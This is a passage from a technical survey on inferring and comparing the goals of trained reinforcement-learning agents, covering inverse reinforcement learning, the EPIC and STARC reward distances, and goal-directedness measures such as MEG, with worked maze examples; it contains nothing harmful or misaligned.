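One response to these problems is to learn the behavioural model from data. This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann if some of the data come from agents whose rewards the experimenter already knows, because those rewards provide information that behaviour alone does not. Armstrong and Mindermann call one early attempt a promising first try. It started from a noisily rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Skalse and Abate report that a 2019 study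 by Shah and others, separate from the work on goal misgeneralization, learned the behavioural model and the reward in two different steps and concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties.

For artificial agents, the known rewards could come from calibration agents like those described earlier. For each algorithm, experimenters could train agents on true gaps of 0.1, 1 and 3 and record how often each one chooses the better action. If the agents were softmax with an unknown temperature, experimenters could work out the temperature from these rates. If they were epsilon-greedy, the rate would be the same for all three gaps, showing that their choices contain no information about the size of the gap. Experimenters would still have to assume that the rule fitted to the calibration agents also applies to agents with unknown goals. Even when trained by the same algorithm,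 an agent that always found the cheese in the corner during training may make different mistakes in new mazes from one trained with the cheese in random places.

### Using the known action rule

An experimenter who has trained an agent can also look up its action rule, temperature and discount factor. If the behavioural model is right, both softmax models then determine the reward's scale, and leave open only those other changes to the reward that don't affect how policies rank. In the two-action example, correcting for the known temperatures gives a reward gap of 1.0 for both softmax agents, so the gaps can be compared numerically, which choice rates don't allow. The experimenter can do the same for the epsilon-greedy agent by replacing its action rule with softmax at test time. If its network has learned values of 1 and 0 for the two actions, sampling at temperature 1 picks the better action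 73% of the time, and IRL again returns a gap of 1.0.

This substitution works for action-value methods because their outputs estimate return. The scores behind a PPO agent's probabilities do not estimate return, as the example with the growing gap shows, and neither do the outputs of an evolved network. Even if the experimenter knows the exact action rule for these agents, they cannot assume that a score difference of 2 means twice as much reward as a difference of 1.

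The action rule covers only the last step, from values to actions. The behavioural model must also describe how the agent gets from a reward to its values, which depends on the learning algorithm. With the damaged robots, the experimenter can infer a reward consistent with 5 from both, but only by using the undamaged transition function for the Q-learning robot and the damaged one for the evolved robot. A theorem provides the right choice for each algorithm in that small environment, but there is no such theorem for neural networks in unfamiliar mazes. If a DQN agent's network overestimates the value of a dead end, the agent will go there, and an experimenter who assumes accurate values will infer a reward for dead ends, mistaking an error in generalisation for a goal.

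### Using the agent's training history

Some IRL methods use the policies an agent passes through during training, not only the final one. They typically assume that each update moves the policy in the direction that increases expected reward, so the update's direction and size provide evidence about the reward. This works well for the policy-gradient agent with two scores. When the scores are equal, one update with a learning rate of 0.01 increases the difference between them by 0.005 times the true reward gap. An experimenter who sees an increase of 0.005 can conclude that the gap is 1, regardless of how long training continues afterward.

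The same calculation fails for a Q-learning agent. Suppose it also starts with equal values, uses the same learning rate and updates both values at each step. The first step increases the difference by 0.01, so an experimenter who assumes gradient updates would infer a gap of 2. Once the agent has learned the right values, they stop changing, and the inferred gap would fall to 0 although the agent still values one action 1 more than the other. An evolution strategy that keeps the best candidates would cause a different error, because doubling every reward leaves the ranking of the candidates unchanged. The same ones survive, so their history contains no information about the size of the reward. Researchers usually train PPO with an optimiser that rescales each update, and the experimenter would have to model that too. A method built on gradient updates therefore makes errors that depend on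 the algorithm. Experimenters who used a separate method for each algorithm would have to check each method on agents with known rewards.

Even with the right update rule, an experimenter could not determine whether the agent had learned to seek the cheese or the corner. The updates depend on the training reward, which the experimenter chose and already knows. If the cheese was in the corner in every training maze, rewarding the cheese and rewarding the corner would have produced the same updates, so the training history cannot show which one the agent will seek when they are apart.

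## Comparing the rewards recovered from two agents

After inferring a reward function from each of two agents, an experimenter still has to decide whether the two functions describe the same goal. Subtracting one from the other doesn't answer this, because reward functions with very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 100, for example, doesn't change the agent's decisions. Numerically close functions can also lead to opposite behaviour, as with a reward of 0.01 for reaching the cheese and a penalty of 0.01 for reaching it.

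### Equivalent rewards

Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward when action a leads from state s to state s′. The simplest harmless change is positive scaling:

R₂(s, a, s′) = c R₁(s, a, s′), with c > 0.

Potential shaping adds a term that depends only on the two states:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor and the potential Φ can assign any number to each state. Suppose IRL returns a single reward of 1 at the cheese for one agent. For another, it returns the same reward plus 0.1 for every step towards the cheese and minus 0.1 for every step away. Without discounting, the second reward is a shaped version of the first, with a potential of −0.1 per step of distance. Walking back and forth earns nothing extra, and every route from a given square to the cheese earns the same bonus. The detour in the earlier example, with its reward of 49.5 and penalty of 50, was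 also a case of potential shaping.

Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same:

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)],

where S′ is the random next state. The two rewards on slippery ground were related in this way. Potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, but redistribution is harmless only for a particular transition function, which is why the same two rewards disagreed on firm ground.

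According to *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), two reward functions rank all policies in an environment in the same order if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other, so any other difference changes how some policies are ranked.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first removes potential shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

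C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The experimenter chooses the distributions from which the random states S and S′ and the random action A come. Raising the potential of s′ raises the first term, but it lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by an amount that exactly compensates. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is

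D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Correlation ignores scale, so positive scaling doesn't affect the result either.

EPIC can distinguish between rewards that produce identical behaviour in one environment. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a grid of nine squares with a penalty for falling off a cliff. When every move succeeds, both rewards have the same best policy. When the agent can slip, the best policy for one reward takes a longer route away from the cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

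A small distance also limits how much an agent can lose by following the wrong reward. If an agent follows the best policy for R₂ instead of the best one for R₁, its loss under R₁ is at most

16K‖R₁‖₂ D/(1 − γ),

where ‖R₁‖₂ measures the typical size of the rewards and K depends on how well the sample covers the transitions that the two policies would take. K is at least 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the multiplier is at least 1,600. The distance must therefore be very small before this guarantee says much.

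Skalse and colleagues raise two objections to EPIC. It can give a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically, because it does not remove redistribution. Its guarantee also compares the loss with the size of the individual rewards, when what matters is the difference in return between the best and worst policies. They propose a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which removes all three harmless differences. One version uses the standard form

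C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V gives the values of some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The method then divides each standardised reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss in return under one reward from switching to a policy that scores higher under the other, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. A small distance therefore guarantees that every such switch loses little, and a large distance guarantees that at least one loses a lot. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance.

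STARC uses the transitions of a particular environment, so the experimenter's choice of environment can determine the result. In mazes where the cheese is always in the corner, a reward for cheese and a reward for the corner are equal on every possible transition, so their STARC distance is 0. To distinguish the two rewards, the experimenter has to calculate the distance in mazes where the cheese is not always in the corner. EPIC doesn't need a particular environment, but its result depends in much the same way on which transitions are sampled. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matched the true reward except near a distant spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. When they sampled transitions from an agent acting at random, which rarely reached that spot, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.02. The distance rose to 0.40 when they added transitions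 from an expert.

EPIC's standard form samples broadly, pairing states at random even when no action connects them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate.

Estimates from samples can also be too high. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0. They estimated 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite reward, whose true distance is 2. The order was right, but an experimenter who expected an estimate near 0 for equivalent rewards would have wrongly concluded that the two differed. Before comparing DQN with PPO, it would therefore help to measure the distance between pairs of agents with the same known goal.

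### Three actions and a misleading distance

Even an exact distance compares only the recovered rewards, which include any error from the behavioural model. Suppose two agents each choose once among three actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to them, one with a softmax temperature of 1 and the other with 0.5. If the experimenter assumes a temperature of 1 for both, IRL returns (1, 0.5, 0) for the first and (2, 1, 0) for the second, up to an additive constant. In this simple case, EPIC's standard form subtracts the average reward. The correlation between the two results is 1, so their distance is 0, which is correct because the agents value the actions identically.

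As with the three corridors earlier, IRL cannot tell apart the two worse actions of an epsilon-greedy agent with the same values, so it returns (1, 0, 0), up to scale. The correlation with (1, 0.5, 0) is 0.87 and the distance is √((1 − 0.87)/2) ≈ 0.26. The next table compares this error with some real differences in reward:

| Agent compared with a softmax agent that has values (1, 0.5, 0) | Recovered reward, up to scale | Distance |
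|---|---|---|
| Softmax, same values, another temperature | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, same values | (1, 0, 0) | 0.26 |
| Softmax, middle action worth 0.9 | (1, 0.9, 0) | 0.21 |
| Softmax, first two values swapped | (0.5, 1, 0) | 0.50 |

Changing only the action rule produces a larger distance than raising the value of the middle action from 0.5 to 0.9. The error can also hide a real difference. The rewards recovered from two epsilon-greedy agents with values of (1, 0.9, 0) and (1, 0, 0) have a distance of 0, although the agents' true rewards are 0.46 apart.

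The distance also changes as a policy-gradient agent trains. If the agent from the earlier example chooses among these three actions, its first update changes their scores in proportion to the true rewards, so the distance from the true rewards starts at 0. As the agent chooses the best action more often, that action's score pulls away from the other two, and the distance grows to about 0.10 after 500 updates and 0.15 after 1,000. It approaches 0.26 as training continues. An experimenter could therefore conclude that a PPO agent and a softmax DQN agent have different goals only because the PPO agent trained for longer.

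With only two options, such as the cheese and the corner, the distance is even less informative. Each agent has only two rewards, so the correlation between the agents' rewards is always 1 or −1 (unless either agent is indifferent), and the distance shows only whether they prefer the same option (0) or different ones (1). EPIC and STARC both discard the scale of the reward, so neither can show that one agent seeks the cheese more strongly than another.

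### Observing an agent in several environments

EPIC and STARC treat equivalent rewards as the same, but an agent's behaviour in one environment may also fit rewards that would lead to different behaviour in other environments. Skalse and Abate show that under the three standard behavioural models, this ambiguity is harmless if the experimenter uses the reward in the environment where it was inferred. There is no such guarantee for new environments.

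Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how large the ambiguity is for an agent that maximises reward plus entropy. If τ is the weight on entropy, every reward that fits the agent's policy π has the form

r(s, a) = τ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where v can be any function of the state. In a maze with 50 squares and four actions, there are 200 rewards to find. The policy provides only three independent probabilities per square, or 150 numbers, which leaves 50 unknowns, one for each square. An agent that always takes its best action reveals much less. Cao and colleagues point out that any positive reward for the chosen action and zero for the others would explain its behaviour.

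A second environment can remove most of this ambiguity. In 2016, Amin and Singh studied this idea for an observer who can choose the environments. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors in the same environment, can determine the reward up to a constant. In the detour example, the extra reward and penalty cancel at only one discount factor, so an experimenter who observes agents at two discount factors can tell whether the reward contains them.

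Whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward depends on their transitions. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they do not if one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same shaped reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this condition into a test that the experimenter can run in advance. The test combines the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments in a matrix and computes its rank, the number of linearly independent columns. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1, or 99 for the maze with 50 squares. However, small errors in estimated transition probabilities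 can change the rank.

Rolland and colleagues also found that if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The layout of a maze is such a part, because it stays fixed for the whole episode. IRL could add a bonus of 5 per step in some mazes and 0 in others without changing what any agent should do. This bonus doesn't matter for a comparison of goals, and STARC is unaffected by it, but EPIC may register a difference because its standard form includes impossible jumps from one maze to another.

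The theorems assume an agent that is optimal for the same reward in every environment, apart from randomness due to the entropy term. People and planners with an accurate model can work out what to do when a wall moves, but a trained network with fixed weights may not. In a maze used by Gleave and colleagues, policies trained with the wall in one position ran into it when it was moved. As with the dead ends earlier, an IRL program would infer that the agent's error was its goal, so observing the agent in more environments would make the result worse.

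It is safer to keep the agent's weights fixed and leave out mazes where it fails than to retrain it in each new maze. Retraining would restore its competence but might change the goal being measured. If DQN and PPO agents fail in different mazes, the experimenter should compare them only in mazes where both succeed, and repeat the rank test on those mazes. The entropy assumption is also restrictive, because soft actor-critic is the only algorithm discussed here designed to satisfy it.

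### Training a new agent on the recovered reward

Researchers can check a recovered reward by training a new agent on it in a changed environment. If the reward captures the goal and not just one route to it, the new agent should find another route when the old one is blocked. Fu, Luo and Levine used such a test in 2017 for adversarial IRL, a method that trains a reward network and a policy together. The policy learns to imitate an expert, while the reward network learns to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's.

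Gleave and colleagues used the same maze, in which a point has to move around a wall to a goal. They learned rewards by several methods from data generated with a known true reward, trained new policies on each reward with nine seeds, and scored them by the true reward. They did this both in the original maze and in one where the wall had moved:

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
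|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences between paths | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The rewards from both versions of adversarial IRL failed when used to train new policies, even in the original maze, where the generators had done well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the paths the generators took but wrong elsewhere, where a new policy spends much of its early training. Successful imitation is therefore weak evidence that a reward describes the imitated agent's goal.

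The test is itself noisy, because a new policy can fail to learn even from a correct reward. When the wall was moved, policies trained on the true reward did slightly worse than those trained on a reward learned from preferences. An experimenter who recovers rewards from a DQN agent and a PPO agent should train all the new policies with the same algorithm, so that differences in training aren't mistaken for differences in reward.

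A more recent method produces rewards that people can read. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions as Python code and revise them until they separated an expert's behaviour from other behaviour. They then trained PPO agents on these rewards. On a simulated four-legged robot, these agents scored 5,707 or 6,085, depending on the language model, compared with 6,239 for agents trained on the true reward and 4,308 for adversarial IRL. On a simulated humanoid, adversarial IRL scored 6,512, while GRACE scored at most 5,921.

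High returns of this kind show that a reward is useful for training, but several different rewards could produce them in the same environment. The code may be more useful than the scores for comparing two trained agents, since an experimenter could check whether one program refers to the cheese and the other to the corner. But a language model may be biased towards goals that seem sensible to people, and if this affected the results for both agents, the bias could hide an unusual goal in one of them.

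### A test on language models

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar et al., 2024) applied IRL to language models whose training reward was known. The researchers used PPO to train two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text, with a reward based on a toxicity classifier. They then set this reward aside and tried to recover it from pairs of texts, each with a non-toxic output from the trained model and a toxic one from the original model. The recovered reward was a weighted sum of the original model's internal activations. Its weights were chosen to give the non-toxic texts higher scores, and wrong rankings counted for more than correct ones when choosing them.

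On a test set of 500 sentences, half of them toxic, the reward recovered from the smaller model classified 84.2% correctly, and the reward recovered from the larger model 88.5%. When the original PPO training had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. This control suggests that the accuracy of the recovered rewards depends on what the trained model does.

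Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic text fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the recovered reward and to 6.7% with the original reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3% with the recovered reward and to 22.2% with the original.

These results are less informative about unknown goals. The experimenters chose toxicity in advance and used it to select the pairs, so they were testing for a distinction they had already made. In addition, the accuracy figures measure agreement with toxicity labels, not with the reward used in training. The recovered rewards matched the labels slightly better than the training reward did, so they must have differed from it on some sentences.

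The recovered reward was also not unique. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a version after each of 60 rounds of IRL on the smaller model. Eight of the versions they examined classified sentences about equally well but assigned different scores. Some gave large penalties to toxic text, and others gave large rewards to non-toxic text. This variation is a source of error when measuring a model's goal, although Joselowitz and colleagues regard it as an advantage because a user can choose the version that suits a task. Some of it may be only differences in scale and offset, which can be removed by correlating the scores over the same sentences.

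Non-toxic and toxic sentences had average scores of 11.1 and 1.1 for the smaller model, and 7.1 and −18.6 for the larger one. The gap is 2.6 times as large for the larger model, but this may not reflect a stronger aversion to toxic text, because the researchers required a minimum margin of 10 for that model and only 5 for the smaller one. Dividing each gap by the typical spread of the scores gives 2.7 and 1.9, a much smaller difference. Even this difference could arise because the larger network's activations make toxic text easier to recognise, rather than because the models learned to pursue different things.

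## Scoring an agent against a list of candidate goals

An experimenter who already suspects that an agent seeks either the cheese or the corner can calculate how well each candidate goal predicts the agent's behaviour, which is simpler than searching for a reward function. Like a choice test, this calculation works for agents trained by any algorithm, but the score also depends on how competent the agent is and how randomly it acts.

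### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a formula. The formula, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it optimises a given goal than by guessing at random.

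The experimenter first writes the candidate goal as a utility function U, for example 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. Some policies achieve a high average utility and others a low one. For each achievable average, the experimenter finds the policy that achieves it while acting as randomly as possible. These policies form a family that runs from perfect pursuit of the goal, through random behaviour, to perfect avoidance. The experimenter then picks the member of the family that best predicts the agent's actions:

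MEG_U(π) = max E_π[Σ (ln π_m(a | s) − ln(1/n))],

where the maximum is over members π_m of the family, the sum is over the agent's decisions and n is the number of available actions. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

In a Markov decision process, the members of the family are the softmax policies of the maximal causal entropy model from IRL. The algorithm fits the inverse temperature, β, separately for each agent and goal, whereas in IRL the experimenter assumes a temperature. It calculates the softmax policy for the current β and compares that policy's average utility with the agent's. It raises β if the agent does better, lowers β if the agent does worse, and repeats. Doubling the utility function halves the fitted β, so the score doesn't change.

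MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that does so 80% of the time scores about 0.19.

### One decision among four actions

Suppose an agent chooses once among four actions. One leads to the cheese, one to the corner and two to bare walls. The agent values the cheese at 1 and everything else at 0. For the cheese goal, each policy in the family takes the cheese action with some probability p and each of the other three actions with probability (1 − p)/3.

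If the agent always goes to the cheese, the best member has p = 1 and predicts every choice with certainty. A random guess gives each choice a probability of 1/4, so the score is ln 4 = 1.39. An epsilon-greedy agent with epsilon at 0.2 goes to the cheese 85% of the time, because a quarter of its random actions also lead there. The best member has p = 0.85, and the score is

0.85 ln 0.85 + 0.15 ln 0.05 + ln 4 = 0.80.

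The same calculation for two softmax agents, and for the corner as a candidate goal, gives:

| Action rule | Share of choices for the cheese | Cheese score | Corner score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best action | 100% | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.2 | 85% | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.5 | 71% | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 48% | 0.12 | 0.02 |

As with the choice-test scores, the cheese ranks first for every agent, but the scores can't be compared between agents. The first agent never goes to the corner, yet its corner score is more than twice the last agent's cheese score.

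An agent that never visits the corner gets a positive corner score because the family includes policies that avoid the goal, which makes the agent easy to predict. This can also distort the ranking of goals for a single agent. If an agent goes to the cheese 40% of the time, to each of the two walls 30% of the time and never to the corner, it scores 0.05 for the cheese and 0.29 for the corner. MacDermott and colleagues mention a correction that makes the score negative whenever the agent does worse on the goal than a random policy would. They left it out for simplicity, but anyone ranking candidate goals needs it.

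### Why the score follows the return

For a single decision, a softmax policy satisfies ln π(a) = βU(a) − ln Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average of ln π(a) over the agent's choices is β times the agent's average utility, minus ln Z, and Z does not depend on the agent. In longer tasks the soft values of successive states cancel, which leaves the same kind of expression. MEG for a known goal is therefore in effect a rescaled return, so two agents with the same average utility on a candidate goal get the same score for it, even if one is a softmax agent and the other is epsilon-greedy.

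In one maze with predictable moves and a goal that the agent either reaches or doesn't, the score becomes

q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)),

where q is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal and r is the share for an agent acting at random. This is an advantage over counting arrivals. An agent that wanders into nearby cheese as often as chance predicts scores 0 for it.

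The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach by chance. Suppose a random agent reaches the cheese in 30% of episodes and the corner in 1%. A PPO agent that samples its actions reaches the cheese in 60% and the corner in 40%. Although it goes to the cheese more often, it scores only 0.19 for the cheese and 1.18 for the corner. A DQN agent might have the same mild preference but always take its best action. It might then reach the cheese every time, and would score 1.20 for the cheese and −0.01 for the corner (with the sign correction). The two rankings differ only because of the action rule. To compare rankings across algorithms, the experimenter should put the candidate goals where a random agent reaches them about equally often. The signed scores then rank the goals by how often the trained agent reaches them.

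### The same goal with more random slips

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent gets 10 for being on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else, and wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. They scored epsilon-greedy policies with different rates of random actions, first against the environment's reward and then against the best-fitting utility function that a small neural network could find:

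| Epsilon | Score for the environment's reward | Score for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

The rows differ only in epsilon, yet the first score falls by a factor of 12 as epsilon rises from 0.1 to 0.5. In a separate experiment, a policy optimal for the one-square goal scored 37.8. The gap between 37.8 and 2.4 is large probably because even rare slips near the cliff greatly reduce the return, and the score follows the return.

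In the separate experiment, the researchers also made the goal easier by extending it from one square to two, three and four squares along each edge. Policies that were optimal for their own reward scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The lower scores did not mean weaker goals, because doing well on a goal is less evidence that the agent pursues it when many policies do well on it. The search over utility functions still gave scores above 30 in each case, because the agents headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained their behaviour better.

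Searching over utility functions also makes the comparison between algorithms less certain. The search can stop at a function that isn't the best one, so the resulting score is only a lower bound. If the search worked better on one algorithm's policies, that alone would raise their scores.

### Allowing for competence

A clumsy agent that wants the cheese gets a low MEG score for it, just as a skilled agent with little interest in the cheese does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these cases by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

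GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_0]) / (E[R_c] − E[R_0]).

Here R_π is the agent's return on the task, R_0 is the return of a random policy, and R_c is the best return possible for an agent with the same relevant capabilities. A score of 1 means the agent does as well as it can, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would show that the experimenter had underestimated the agent's capabilities.

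To estimate R_c, the researchers break the task into parts and test the agent on each part separately. In one experiment, a language model was given three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The model could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers by adding these errors to the true heights and stacking the two blocks that appeared tallest. The average height of the simulated towers was their estimate of R_c.

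With four blocks, two chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the tallest two reach 17 cm. Suppose a model could average at most 16.8 cm given its measuring errors, but its towers average 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15) = 0.67. A second model builds equally tall towers but measures too poorly to do any better, so it scores 1. All the numbers except the 15 and 17 are invented.

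Everitt and colleagues ran eight language models in March and April 2025, with 30 seeds for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most scored below 1 on this task. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run of a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went on without doing so. To test whether the models did worse only because the text had grown longer, the researchers led Gemini models through the parts one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the whole task, so length was not the full explanation.

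The method is harder to apply to a maze agent, because the experimenter can't instruct it to look for the cheese. An agent trained to run to the corner will ignore the cheese in an ability test for the same reason it does in the main test. The experimenter would have to use new mazes with the cheese in the corner and measure a skill that both goals require, such as taking the correct turn at a junction.

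Suppose a PPO agent takes a wrong turn at 5% of junctions in these mazes and a DQN agent at 1%, and that reaching the cheese elsewhere takes ten correct turns in a row. If reaching the cheese were their goal, they would succeed in about 0.95¹⁰ = 60% and 0.99¹⁰ = 90% of episodes. A random agent would almost never succeed, so each agent's score is approximately its actual success rate divided by this expected rate. If the PPO agent actually reaches the cheese in 57% of episodes and the DQN agent in 72%, their scores are 0.95 and 0.80. The PPO agent scores higher despite reaching the cheese less often because it comes closer to its expected rate. Some of the PPO agent's wrong turns come from sampling its actions, so correcting for errors also removes some of the effect of the action rule.

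This correction makes scores more numerically comparable than MEG does, but it assumes that the agents can navigate to the cheese as well as they navigate to the corner. An agent that has only learned to go up and to the right cannot do this, and its low score would be mistaken for a lack of interest in the cheese. Everitt and colleagues tested only language models, with goals stated in the prompt, so their work doesn't show how well the correction holds across reinforcement learning algorithms.

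### A classifier trained on Q-learning policies

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) score a policy against whole classes of goals instead of particular ones. They generate some policies by drawing a random reward function and finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it, and others by choosing actions at random. The goal-directedness of a policy is how many times more likely the first procedure is to produce it than the second. Calculating this ratio directly is impractical, so they train a classifier to distinguish the two sets of policies. If the sets are equally large and the classifier gives a policy a probability p of belonging to the first, the policy's score is p/(1 − p). In another version, they compare policies for sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most states, with policies for dense rewards, which vary in every state. They expect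 sparse rewards to produce policies that plan further ahead.

In their first experiments, Xu and Rivera solved random ten-state environments exactly, so no learning algorithm could affect the policies. Exact solutions were impractical for the game Taxi, which has 500 states and six actions, so they used Q-learning. They trained 50 agents on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, for 10,000 episodes each. They gave the classifier only the best action in every state and withheld the action values, because these were much smaller for agents trained on sparse rewards and the classifier could have relied on their size.

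The classifiers separated the two kinds of Q-learning policy well, but tests on other policies were inconclusive. One of these tests comes close to comparing algorithms. Xu and Rivera used Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method, to produce new policies. The classifiers put these in the same class as Q-learning policies trained on the game's normal reward, but with less confidence. Xu and Rivera suspect that the search process itself interfered with the classification. The search also used the Q-learning agents' tables to simulate play, which weakens the comparison.

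The classifiers failed outright on another test, in which Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the agent got stuck in loops. The scores stayed about the same. They also did not change when the researchers swapped every action for a neighbouring one while keeping the agent still wherever it had stood still before. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring how often the agent stays in one place.

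The classifier can be applied to any agent that takes one action per state, including a PPO agent or an evolved one, but there is little reason to trust its output. Q-learning, PPO and evolution may leave different actions in states that the agent seldom visits, and a classifier trained only on Q-learning policies cannot have learned which of these differences to ignore. Xu and Rivera warn that the classifier could be measuring how much training a policy received. An experimenter could check this by training the classifier on sparse and dense policies from Q-learning and PPO, then testing it on evolved policies with known rewards. Even a classifier that passed this test could not show whether an agent seeks the cheese or the corner, since both are sparse goals.

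### Does the score depend on the observer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system, and the observer chooses the model. Their main argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. A tennis player who wants to win a match and one who wants to win it by a certain margin may behave alike. A mouse might seek a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the observer has to decide which of these to include in the list of candidate goals.

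MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables, and that if the utility function can refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They also prove that if an outcome, such as the agent's final square, fully determines whether the agent gets the cheese, that outcome scores at least as high as the cheese when the experimenter uses the best utility function for each. A high score for one candidate therefore doesn't prove that it is the agent's final aim.

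*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the measure on the grounds that it makes the observer's choices explicit, while accepting that a high score shows only that maximising some utility function approximates the behaviour well. This may be enough for comparing algorithms. If the experimenter uses the same mazes, variables and candidate goals for every agent, those choices can't by themselves make two identically behaving agents score differently.

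Scoring agents against a list of candidate goals can hide a difference between them. Suppose a DQN agent always goes to the top-right corner and a PPO agent goes to any square along the right-hand wall. If "the right-hand wall" is the only candidate, both get the highest possible score. Adding "the corner" separates them, because only the DQN agent always goes there. As with choice tests, a finding that two algorithms produce the same goal depends on which goals are on the list.

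Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a maze with no cheese, where every policy is equally good at getting cheese and random wandering looks the same as a search. Every policy has a MEG of 0 there, which they consider a flaw because 0 is also the highest possible score in that maze. But MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence, and a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether an agent wants cheese. Testing the agent in another maze solves this problem.

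A further objection is that different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, which is a problem for methods that examine a network's internals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given their raw weights could not identify which task each network had learned. The same point supports behavioural scores, because a DQN agent and an evolved agent that behave identically get the same score even if they work differently inside.

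Behavioural scores also have limits. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions under which behaviour can in principle identify a goal: the observer sees everything and can design new environments, and the agent maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to those environments. An experimenter working with maze agents can meet the two conditions on the observer. The other two depend on the agent, and some learning algorithms may come closer to meeting them than others.

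Rajcic and Søgaard are still open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. A small maze with a short list of goals is such a setting, and the experimenter could check the scores using calibration agents with known goals, without having to settle what a goal is.

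## Reading and steering the goal inside a maze-solving network

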